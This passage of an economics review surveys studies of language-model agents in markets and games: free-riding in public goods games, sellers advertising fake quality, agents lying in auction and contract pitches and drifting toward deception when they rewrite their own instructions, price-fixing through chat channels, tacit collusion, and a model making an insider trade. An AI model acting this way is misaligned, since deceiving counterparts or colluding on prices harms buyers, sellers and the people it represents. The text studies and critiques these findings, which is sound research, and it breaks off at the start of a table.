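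Some mechanisms reward manipulation. An agent that submits a profitable false ranking under the Boston mechanism is playing the game as economists describe it, and shows that it can find a best reply. A designer who dislikes the result has to change the rules.

Exploitation in the strict sense means gaining from the rules in a way their designer did not intend. Suppose a taxi platform pays idle drivers to move to busy districts. A driver who was about to go there anyway could wait for the payment first. The driver would break no rule and tell no lie, but the platform would be paying for a trip that would have happened without the payment.

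Deception means misleading someone, for example by advertising a poor product as a good one. Rule-breaking means doing what the rules forbid. One act can belong to several of these categories. A seller who lies because ratings appear only after a delay both deceives buyers and exploits the rating system. Members of a bidding ring may break the law even though the auction accepts all their bids.

### Free-riding with and without sanctions

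The best-known evidence that reasoning makes models more selfish comes from a game with no hidden gap at all. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first joins one of two institutions, only one of which lets its members reward and punish each other. Each agent then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its institution's fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the members, so an agent that contributes c tokens gets

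20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) ÷ N,

where N is the number of members. With all seven agents in one institution, each token returns only 0.23 to its contributor, so contributing nothing is best, as in Teo's public goods game. The same holds whenever an institution has at least two members. (An agent that is alone gets back 1.6 for each token and should contribute everything.) If nobody contributes, each agent ends the round with 40 tokens, including another 20 that it receives for the sanctioning stage. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 52.

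Sanctions change this calculation. A reward costs the giver one token and gives the recipient one, while a punishment costs the giver one token and takes three from the recipient. An agent that contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything earns 15.4 more tokens than it would by contributing fully. If each of the other six then spends one token on punishing it, the agent loses 18, so an agent that expects this should contribute.

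Contributing nothing can still be an equilibrium, because punishing costs a token and brings the punisher no immediate benefit. If selfish agents know which round is the last, none will punish in that round, so none will contribute either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Full contribution can also be an equilibrium, because if everyone expects free-riders to be punished, nobody free-rides and nobody has to pay to punish. The printed prompts give the number of the current round but not the total, which makes it harder for agents to reason backwards from the end. A model that free-rides in the institution with sanctions is therefore not necessarily playing better than one that contributes.

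The table counts a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | Chose sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
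| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94 percent of its tokens, slightly more than people did in the 2006 experiment the study is based on. The other three models without reasoning training contributed around 70 percent. The five reasoning setups, all from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, averaged 48 percent, more than the 40 percent reported in summaries of the study.

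Every reasoning setup contributed less than every ordinary model, but only the two o1 models free-rode in most rounds, and one of them, o1-preview, ran only once. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept contributing about half its tokens whatever the others did. Its contributions rose with its reasoning effort, though one would expect them to fall if longer reasoning made a model more selfish. The high-effort version ran only once, so the rise may be noise.

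Free-riding was not profitable in these groups. The o1-mini agents earned slightly less than the 40 tokens they would have had if none of them had contributed or punished, because they were playing against agents that reasoned the same way. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned even less, at 37 tokens per agent per round. Under the payoff formulas, their contributions would have earned them about 47.5 before any punishments, so punishments must have cost them more than 10.

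This study compares models with and without reasoning training, but it does not isolate the effect of that training, because the reasoning models all come from one developer and the ordinary ones come from three. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 would have been better, since they share a base model, but the study did not include R1. The study offers little evidence that size has an effect, since GPT-4o-mini contributed slightly more than GPT-4o.

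### Sellers who say they would cheat

The public goods game is designed to tempt players to free-ride, whereas a reputation system is supposed to remove the temptation to cheat. A seller who profits from the system's weak points is therefore exploiting the rules in the strict sense. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace with ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. Every buyer and seller ran on GPT-4o, so the study does not test the effect of model size or reasoning training.

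Sellers decide what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. The platform bases the price on the advertised quality, and buyers learn the actual quality only after paying.

| Produced, advertised | Cost | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Low, low | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Low, high | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

Buyers then give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which appears on its public record after a delay. In each round, the researchers also asked every seller how it would act in five hypothetical situations, with two answers to choose from for each. They kept these exchanges out of the seller's memory.

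| Situation | Chose the exploiting answer |
|---|---|
| The market is about to close and delete all reputations | 100% |
| A new identity would erase many bad reviews | 63% |
| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about the seller | 43% |
| Low prices would build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear after a delay | 16% |

The answers measure stated intent, and the questions already contain the exploit, so they are weak evidence for Lei and colleagues' conclusion that the sellers exploit weaknesses in the reputation system autonomously. The question about the final round asks whether the seller would switch to low quality "to maximize" its final profit. A seller that says yes has not discovered the exploit itself, and selling a low-quality product is honest if it is advertised as low quality. The wording may also explain some of the differences between rows. Only 16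 percent chose the exploiting answer about delayed ratings, which is the only exploiting answer that requires the seller to say it plans to act "dishonestly".

The sellers cheated much less than their answers suggest. Low-quality products advertised as high-quality made up 26 percent of listed units in the runs with the questions, and 13 percent of sales in the runs that Lei and colleagues used to compare market rules. Sellers took a new identity about 11 times per run, out of 100 opportunities to act, although they could not do so in the earliest rounds.

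In theory, every unit would be a fake, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer and a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. With a budget of $18 per round, a seller could make nine fakes and earn $54, or four honest high-quality products and earn $16. Over a full run, ten sellers could have earned $5,400 by always cheating or $1,600 by always selling four honest products. The GPT-4o sellers earned $1,234, less than either strategy would have made them.

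Some of this restraint was reasonable given what the sellers knew. Their instructions said that buyers had limited budgets and that a better rating might attract more buyers. A seller could have learned that neither mattered, but only by noticing a pattern in the results of earlier rounds.

Lei and colleagues then added a warrant, an $8 deposit that a seller can attach to a claim of high quality. A buyer who receives a fake can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller then loses the deposit. If buyers challenge a share p of fakes, a warranted fake earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average. This is less than the $4 from an honest sale when buyers challenge more than a quarter of fakes. With warrants available, fakes fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625.

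But the warrant was optional, and buyers still bought everything. According to the paper's appendix, a rational seller would have left the warrant off its fakes and kept the full $6. The new rule worked partly because GPT-4o rarely exploited this gap.

### Deception without instructions

*Do Language Models Deceive?* reports that language models bidding in art auctions behaved deceptively in 44 percent of competitive interactions, although nobody had told them to. Their tactics included pretending not to be interested and misdirecting rivals, and what they told others differed from their private reasoning.

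A bidder in an art auction could profit by pretending not to be interested. The models valued a work far more highly when they saw documents about its origin, which suggests they treated its value as partly common to all bidders. If rivals take one bidder's enthusiasm as a sign of quality, hiding that enthusiasm may keep the price down. Human collectors do this too, and auction rules seldom forbid it.

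The 44 percent is hard to compare with other rates because the models classified their own tactics. A model could label ordinary discretion as deception, or fail to label real deception. The figure also pools several frontier models, so it doesn't show whether larger models or reasoning models deceive more.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) do make the second comparison in *Evolving Deception*, a study of bids for service contracts. They gave competing agents private descriptions of what they could really deliver and told them to win a client's business. They tested three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) and three others (Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2) in 50 scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and also checked each pitch against the private description.

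When the instructions did not mention deception, the reasoning models made at least one false claim in 86 to 94 percent of single-pitch sessions, and the other models did so in 84 to 88 percent. The averages were 90 and 87 percent, a difference of one or two scenarios per model. With explicit permission to deceive, the averages were 94 and 93 percent. The reasoning models also did not tell more lies per session or clearly win more often. Rates this close to 100 percent leave little room for a difference, so the two groups might still differ on a task with less incentive to lie.

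Letting the agents learn from experience had a much larger effect. After one session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. Where deception was allowed, Qwen's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent and its pitches became more deceptive. GPT-5's reached 46 percent. Ying and colleagues also found that the agents drifted towards deception when they revised their strategies without guidance about honesty.

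Outside markets, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu et al., 2026) tested 16 models on prompts that gave them no obvious reason to deceive. Deception increased with task difficulty for most models, and greater model capacity did not always reduce it. This is evidence against assuming that more capable models will be more honest, but it does not show that they will be less honest.

### Drivers who learned the platform's rules

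If self-interested agents are good at exploiting rules, explaining the rules to them should cause problems. A European Union directive will soon require ride-hailing platforms to explain the main parameters of their automated decisions to drivers. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulates what might happen if drivers gave these explanations to AI agents. Its main experiment has 500 drivers in Manhattan, each controlled by an agent that tries to maximise that driver's net income.

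The platform pays idle drivers to move to places where it wants more cars. Under a reactive policy, it sends them to districts where it has just lost passengers because no driver was available. Under an anticipatory policy, it forecasts demand and makes an offer only when the expected commission exceeds the payment. Drivers can refuse an offer or move unpaid without one. Some drivers received no explanation of the rules, and others received six plain-language paragraphs explaining them, including how the drivers' own actions affect the platform's decisions.

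| | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offers refused, rules hidden | 78% | 81% |
| Offers refused, rules disclosed | 25% | 27% |
| Change in platform's daily profit | −$5,400 (−3.7%) | +$300 (+0.2%) |
| Change in daily income per driver | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |

Telling the drivers the rules made them far more cooperative, but under the reactive policy this cost the platform money. Drivers who did not know the rules refused most offers, but many then drove without payment to places where the platform wanted them. Once they knew the rules, they took the payments. Much of the extra money went to drivers who moved late in the evening towards districts that had lost passengers earlier but had few new ones by the time the drivers arrived.

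This is closer to an overlooked flaw in the payment rule than to misconduct, since the informed drivers accepted offers exactly as the platform asked. The flaw had cost the platform little only while drivers ignored it. The drivers' average income fell slightly, so they were not especially successful at exploiting it either. The anticipatory policy had no such flaw, and the same change in behaviour did not harm the platform.

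The policy also determined whether AI drivers gained at the other drivers' expense. When 100 or 250 of the 500 drivers used AI agents and the rest followed the platform's instructions, the AI drivers earned $6 to $21 more per day under the reactive policy than they would have by complying. The obedient drivers lost $3 to $7. Under the anticipatory policy, the AI drivers gained $71 to $90, mostly by reaching passengers who would otherwise have gone unserved, and the obedient drivers gained $2 to $10.

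The city results come from a single model, Jev, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions. Wang and Fielbaum compared it with a reasoning model, Claude Haiku 5.5, only in a small market with ten drivers and three districts. Both models earned more and made fewer unpaid moves when given the rules. But the share of offers Haiku refused, calculated from the average numbers of accepted and refused offers, fell only from about 28 to 22 percent under the reactive policy and rose from about 17 to 20 percent under the anticipatory one. The large drop in refusals in Manhattan may therefore not carry over to reasoning models.

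When the rules were hidden, Haiku also moved around too much and earned 17 to 30 percent less than Jev. Disclosing the rules cut this gap by more than half under both policies, and Haiku earned more than Jev under the reactive one. Plain information can therefore make up for part of a difference in play, but the cause of the original gap is unclear because the models differ in far more than reasoning training.

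### More selfish, or better at finding what pays?

If reasoning models do exploit gaps in the rules more than other models, they may be more inclined to put their own payoff first, or they may be no more selfish but better at finding profitable moves. Pointing out the profitable move to the models would help distinguish these explanations, because the difference should shrink if it comes from skill and remain if it comes from disposition. A difference in disposition should also appear when nobody has told the models to maximise their own profit.

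The public goods study is the best evidence for disposition, because its prompts deliberately set no goal. The o1-mini agents supplied their own, and one explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents that became more cooperative over time gave cooperation as a reason 63 percentage points more often than agents that stopped contributing.

However, a Llama agent that contributed all its tokens wrote that its aim was to maximise "the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In the basic game, contributing everything does not maximise an agent's own payoff. The agent also gave a more sensible reason, that its generosity could influence how others rewarded and punished it. At least some of Llama's apparent generosity may therefore be miscalculated self-interest. The prompt also asked agents to "reason deeply about the best strategy", which may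 have led the reasoning models to play to win.

The skill explanation fits the GPT-4o sellers better, because they were willing to manipulate the rules but did it poorly. They chose to exploit the final round every time a question spelled out how, but missed most of the profit available from cheating in the market itself. Hoshino and colleagues' models showed the same pattern when they misreported their preferences under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance and often got a worse match as a result.

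*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a broader objection to inferring a model's disposition from such experiments. It re-examines a well-known study by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade on inside information. The experimenters had supplied the role, the objective and the pressure to perform. When they changed the instructions from permissive to strongly discouraging, the model became much less likely to make the trade, although the opportunity and the pressure were the same. The objection applies equally to agents told to win a contract or maximise a driver's income. Such experiments show what a model will do when given a goal, but not what goal it would adopt by itself.

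Rates of deception are also a poor measure of selfishness. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Agents with aligned goals deceived each other in 29 percent of messages, compared with 22 percent for competing agents. If self-interest alone drove deception, the competing agents should have deceived more. A low rate is also hard to interpret. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), prompting agents in a prediction market to act strategically had no robust effect on how much they deceived each other, and the design could not distinguish whether agents were unwilling or unable to use more complex deceptions.

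The evidence somewhat favours skill over disposition, mainly because models without reasoning training are already quite willing to cheat or manipulate when a prompt gives them a goal. But the buyer that learned to bluff suggests that training can also change disposition, and it is hard to explain by skill alone how the o1 models behaved when they had no stated goal.

Lei and colleagues' market with warrants would be a good setting for separating skill at finding gaps from willingness to exploit them, because it contains a gap that GPT-4o sellers rarely used. Researchers could run the same market with a reasoning model, then tell both models that fakes sell just as well without a warrant. If the reasoning model finds the gap by itself and GPT-4o uses it equally often once told, the models differ in skill. If GPT-4o still uses it less often, the reasoning model is probably more willing to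 cheat.

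## Collusion among bidders and sellers

The GPT-4o sellers that passed off poor products as good ones each acted alone, but agents can often gain more by acting together. A bidding ring, a group of bidders who agree not to compete with each other, can profit even in a second-price auction.

### How a ring beats a second-price auction

Suppose three bidders have values of $40, $35 and $20. If all bid truthfully, the first wins, pays $35 and gains $5. If the second stays out, the price falls to $20 and the first gains $20. The seller loses $15, which the first two bidders can share. The second bidder would have lost anyway, so any payment for staying out makes her better off.

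Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy for each bidder acting alone, but in a bidding ring, one bidder changes her bid so that another gains, and the one who gains pays her outside the auction. The bidders in Shah and colleagues' study could not message or pay each other, so GPT-5-mini's near-perfect bids don't show whether it would join a ring.

The second bidder cannot profit by cheating. If she takes the payment and bids anyway, she can win only by bidding more than the first bidder's $40, and she would then pay $40 for an item worth $35 to her. A lower bid would cost the first bidder money without earning the second bidder anything.

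In a first-price auction, the ring saves money only if the first bidder bids low. Suppose she bids $21, just more than the third bidder could afford to pay. The second bidder can then bid $22, win, and make $13. If the second bidder had kept to the agreement, her equal share of the saving, the difference between $35 and $21, would have been only $7. The first bidder could prevent this by bidding $35, but then there would be no saving to share.

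Even in a second-price auction, the first bidder in a colluding group may refuse to pay afterwards, and the members may lie to each other about their values. *Collusion through communication in auctions* reports theoretical findings that groups that meet only once need strong means of commitment to succeed.

### When collusion lasts

If the same bidders meet repeatedly, the prospect of future profits can take the place of a contract. Suppose a member of the group earns π_C per round while everyone keeps to the agreement. If she cheats, she earns π_D once, and then π_N in every later round because the others go back to competing. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar earned next round. Keeping to the agreement is worthwhile if

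π_C ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ π_D + δπ_N ÷ (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) ÷ (π_D − π_N).

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of permanent punishment, known as a grim trigger, in a model of two sellers. The condition has to hold for every member, so the group can last only if its least patient member meets it.

Suppose n bidders in a repeated first-price auction all value the item at $40. They agree to bid $10 and let chance break the tie, so each earns an average of 30/n dollars per round. A bidder who offers a cent more earns almost $30 that round, but competition then drives bids up to $40 and profits to zero. Keeping to the agreement pays only if δ, the weight a bidder gives to next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 0.50 for two bidders, 0.67 for three, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten.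 It rises because each added bidder reduces everyone's share of the profit from colluding but not the profit from cheating.

Bidders need more patience to collude by taking turns to win than by splitting ties, because the bidder who has just won has the longest wait. The minimum patience required is 0.62 for taking turns and 0.50 for splitting ties with two bidders, and 0.75 and 0.67 with three.

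Patience can also solve the ring's payment problem. Wenzhang Zhang (2022) shows that if buyers' discount factor is high enough, future profits outweigh any gain from cheating on bids or withholding payments. The buyer with the highest value then wins every round at the seller's minimum price.

### Collusion without messages

In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Tolety (2025) tests whether language models can collude in repeated Dutch auctions without communicating. In a Dutch auction, the price moves until a bidder accepts it. Here the price is the payout a platform offers bidders, so they want it to be high.

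For example, suppose a platform raises its payout for a delivery by $1 at a time, and two couriers would each do the job for $10. If both wait for $20, each gets the job half the time and earns $5 on average. A courier who instead accepts at $19 is certain to get the job and earns $9. If competition would otherwise leave them with no profit, the formula above gives a threshold of 0.44 for two couriers and 0.78 for five. Tolety derives a closed-form threshold for his own auction, beyond which no bidder would want to break the arrangement at any point.

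In simulations with several language models, prices were above the competitive level when there were few bidders and returned to it as the number grew, as the theory predicts. Some agents settled on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited patiently, as the incentives encouraged. Tolety concludes that changing the market's structure can do more to prevent collusion than limiting the models' capabilities. However, adding bidders also makes it more likely that at least one will accept early for reasons unrelated to future profits, which is enough to end the waiting. The return to competitive prices therefore does not prove that the agents weighed future profits.

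Pricing experiments also mostly show that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows. In the standard market for these experiments, sellers set prices simultaneously each round, and buyers move gradually towards cheaper sellers. With the usual parameters, the discount factor (the weight sellers put on future profits) needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.56 with four. When Keppo and colleagues used copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the sellers, prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

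The rise from two sellers to three may partly reflect the measure, because the monopoly price is further above the competitive price when there are more sellers. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) avoids this with a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. When the number of sellers went from two to three, the index fell from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5 and from 0.37 to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

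### The wording and the payment rule

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents play 300 first-price auctions in a row. Both bidders valued the item equally, so the equilibrium in a single auction is for each to bid the full value. One prompt included the statement that lower bids lead to lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. Bidders given the first prompt often bid well below value and earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value per round, compared with 0.6 percent for those given the second. Under perfect collusion, with both always bidding zero, each would earn 50 percent.

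Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that simple learning algorithms settle on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones, the opposite of the pattern for bidding rings. In a first-price auction, a bidder wants to outbid a rival by only one increment, which makes it easy for both to return to low bids after experimenting. In a second-price auction, bidders have no such reason to keep their bids close together. Which format better prevents collusion therefore depends on whether bidders can make agreements and payments or can only react to each other's bids.

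Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the auctions more competitive. Fish and colleagues' agents received this information but still bid low under the first prompt.

### Sellers with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* (no date given), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user lechmazur, ranks 13 models by how often they tried to fix prices. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Buyers submitted sealed bids and sellers sealed asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. If a buyer bid $93 and a seller asked $70, they traded at $81.50. A seller that asked for $2 more would gain $1 if it still found a match.

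Agents had instructions to maximise their profit over the whole session. They could message buyers and sellers or stay silent, with no suggestion of what to use the messages for. Many sellers proposed minimum prices or took turns at the best trades. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored how illegal the agents' conduct was, on a scale up to 10. The table shows how often each model scored 7 or more.

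| Model | Reasoning | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Yes | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 71% |
| o4-mini | Yes, medium effort | 62% |
| Qwen-3 235B | Not stated | 57% |
| o3 | Yes, medium effort | 51% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | No | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Off | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 32% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Yes, high effort | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 26% |
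| GPT-4o | No | 23% |
| Grok 3 | Off | 19% |

Excluding Qwen-3, which can run with or without reasoning, the six reasoning models average 55 percent and the six non-reasoning models average 31 percent. When each reasoning model is paired with each non-reasoning model, the reasoning model scores higher in 32 of 36 pairs. The most similar pair, DeepSeek R1 and V3, share a base model, and their scores differ by 45 percentage points. Model size shows no clear effect, since o4-mini scores higher than the larger o3.

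The trend in the scores may not reflect a trend in successful collusion. The scores depend on what agents wrote, so a model that spells out its proposals may score higher even if no other agent follows them. The post does not compare prices with those in markets without messages or report the number of games per model. The grader, o3, had also taken part in the contest.

Some of the conduct o3 flagged is also close to ordinary haggling. Claude Opus 4 repeatedly arranged to ask $40 while a buyer bid $64, so that they would trade at $52. This helped the pair get matched ahead of their rivals, but it is not a cartel of sellers. At least some games also included different models, so a model's score may depend on which models it played against.

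Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, provide better evidence that the chat channel itself affects collusion. The LLM sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. They colluded less when a regulator oversaw them, but started sooner and colluded more when an authority figure pressured them to earn more.

### Reasoning effort, generation and size

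Language models can reach high prices with almost no reasoning. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set four inexpensive models to their lowest reasoning level and had four copies of each compete without exchanging messages. The collusion index reached 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only 0.24 for the DeepSeek model. GPT-5-nano's index was −0.15 because prices in most of its markets drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers left.

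Newer models still charge high prices. Fish and colleagues repeated their two-seller pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, more than two years after testing GPT-4. The median price was 1.72, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers may misjudge the market. In a cartel, members have to respond when one of them cheats. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. If the cut were 10 percent, a rival maximising only its current profit would match 37 percent of it. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort matched all of it, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

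High reasoning effort does not seem to explain why GPT-5.2 punishes price cuts. The open model gpt-oss-20b did not punish them at the same effort level, and neither did Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. The Qwen3-8B test comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than any comparison in the chat-channel ranking, but it used a small model that could not send messages.

Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B against three kinds of rival, using reinforcement learning with profit as the reward. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

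| Rival in training | Prices between copies | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near competitive | None |
| A seller that copies its last price | Slightly above monopoly | None |
| A seller that often undercuts | Slightly above monopoly | Matches the cut |

In the first training run of each kind, shown in the last two rows, both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only the pair in the last row made a 10 percent price cut unprofitable. That result held in only four of nine runs, and in two others the copies undercut each other into a price war. Reinforcement learning for profit therefore does not reliably lead to collusion, because what a model learns depends on the rivals it meets in training.

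There is little evidence that model size affects collusion. For Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Lee and Park's index was −0.82, −0.30 and −1.13 with two sellers, and −0.68, −0.55 and −0.59 with three. All the models earned less than the competitive profit, so these figures reflect poor pricing more than restraint.

### Do copies of one model collude more easily?

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which should help them coordinate without exchanging messages. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at a price of 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. But sellers can coordinate on a price that is too high. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each earned less than half of the competitive profit.

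Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average collusion index was 0.40 in markets where all sellers used the same model and 0.31 in mixed markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest index, 0.92, while a market with one seller from each of the four models had an index of only 0.02. Lee attributes the pattern to particular models. Gemini opens at the highest price, and both Gemini and Claude largely stop adjusting their prices after about 30 rounds, so their markets tend to settle at high prices.

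A seller that keeps its prices high may earn less than a rival that undercuts it. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. The slightly lower price brought DeepSeek more customers and a higher profit, and Gemini rarely responded to being undercut.

Other studies also find that collusion can survive differences between models. Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, and prices rose 21 percent above the competitive level, almost as much as with two matched agents. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow, although the mixed pair took much longer to settle. Agrawal and colleagues found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to collusion than groups that all ran the same model.

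Collusion may depend more on agents' memory than on a shared model. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) replaced one of two colluding agents while collusion was still rewarded. Collusion formed again around the remaining agent, even when the new agent ran a different model. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but partial memory was often enough to sustain it.

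## Whether designers can assume near-rational agents

The designer of an auction or matching rule has to predict how participants will behave. Economic theory assumes that they choose the best action available. Language models often don't, but a designer may only need them to be near-rational, meaning that each loses little payoff compared with its best action. This assumption is reasonable for recent models in simple auctions, but small losses for bidders can still come with a large loss for the seller.

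### What a small mistake costs, and whom

Game theorists call a set of strategies an ε-equilibrium if no player could gain more than ε by switching to another one. If u_i is player i's expected payoff, s_i her strategy and s_−i the strategies of everyone else, the condition is that for every player and every alternative strategy s′_i,

u_i(s′_i, s_−i) − u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≤ ε.

When ε is zero, this is an ordinary equilibrium. The condition limits how much payoff each player gives up, but not how far her action is from the predicted one or how much her mistake harms other people.

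Take a second-price auction in which a bidder values the item at $30 and faces two truthful rivals with values spread evenly from $0 to $49. The highest rival bid m has density 2m/49², so a bid of b earns an average of

∫ (30 − m) × 2m/49² dm = (30b² − 2b³/3) ÷ 49²,

with the integral running from 0 to b. A truthful bid earns $3.75 and a bid of $27 earns $3.64. The second bid is 10 percent too low, but it costs the bidder only 10.5 cents, or 2.8 percent of her expected profit. In general, bidding a share s below value costs her a share s²(3 − 2s) of her profit. Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter.

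The seller's loss does not shrink in this way. If all three bidders shade their bids by the same percentage, the same bidder wins, but the price falls by that percentage.

| All bidders shade by | Each bidder gives up at most | Seller loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% of her profit | 5% of revenue |
| 10% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 20% |
| One third | 25.9% | 33% |

When bidders shade their bids by 10 percent, average revenue drops from $24.50 to $22.05. The bidders have little reason to correct the mistake, because each could gain at most 2.8 percent by bidding truthfully while the others kept shading. They are also better off as a group, since the winner's average profit rises from $12.25 to $14.70.

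The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made this argument about whole economies in 1985. A firm that is slow to adjust its prices may lose almost nothing, but if many firms are slow, the effect on output and employment can be large.

Near-rational bidders can also keep a cartel going where perfectly rational ones could not. Suppose two bidders who both value an item at $40 agree to bid $10 in each of 100 first-price auctions, so that each earns an average of $15 per auction. Perfectly rational bidders would cheat in the last auction, and the agreement would unravel back to the first, as cooperation does in the public goods game. But cheating in the last auction gains a bidder only about $15. Averaged over all 100 auctions, that is 15 cents per auction, or 1 percent of what each bidder earns. If neither bothers with a gain that small, the cartel can last to the end.

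### The case for the assumption

Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They suggest that economists' theories of rule design may fit such machines better than they fit people. Recent models' near-perfect bids in private-value auctions support this, since errors of a few cents cost a bidder almost nothing.

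The assumption can also be useful when it isn't true. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) answers the objection that language models are not rational by pointing out that people are not either. Economists assume rationality as a deliberate simplification to analyse how incentives affect behaviour in many settings. By this standard, a designer who wants to know whether a rule encourages low bids can use the assumption if it predicts the direction of the effect correctly, even if it gets the size wrong. The assumption partly fails even this test for GPT-4o, which keeps much the same plan when the payment rule changes.

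*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a definition of rationality for language models. An agent is (k\*, ε)-rational if it correctly evaluates everything that can happen within k\* steps and chooses the best strategy it can evaluate at that depth with probability at least 1 − ε. It may make mistakes beyond k\* steps, so the definition allows for an agent that plays simple games well and long ones badly.

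Here, though, ε is the probability of a mistake, not its cost, and frequent mistakes can cost less than rare ones. A bidder who always bids $29.90 for an item worth $30 to her errs every time but loses only about a hundredth of a cent. If she instead bids correctly 98 percent of the time but misplaces a decimal point in the rest and bids $300, she loses an average of 13 cents, more than she would by always bidding 10 percent below her value. A designer therefore needs to know how bad the rare errors are as well as how often they occur.

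The same paper estimates that, in well-designed mechanisms, changing the prompt reverses a model's ranking of its options only 1.5 to 3.1 percent of the time. But a low average can include a wording that fails nearly every time, as the "price to win" description did with Claude Sonnet 5. There is also little support for assuming near-rational agents in common-value auctions, where winning GPT-4o bidders paid more than the item could be worth.

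### Agents of unequal strength

Even if every agent in a market plays fairly well, some will play better than others, and people with weaker agents may get worse deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled with each other in a chat channel without consulting the employees.

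Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know about this difference. They exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the Opus-only runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

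| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
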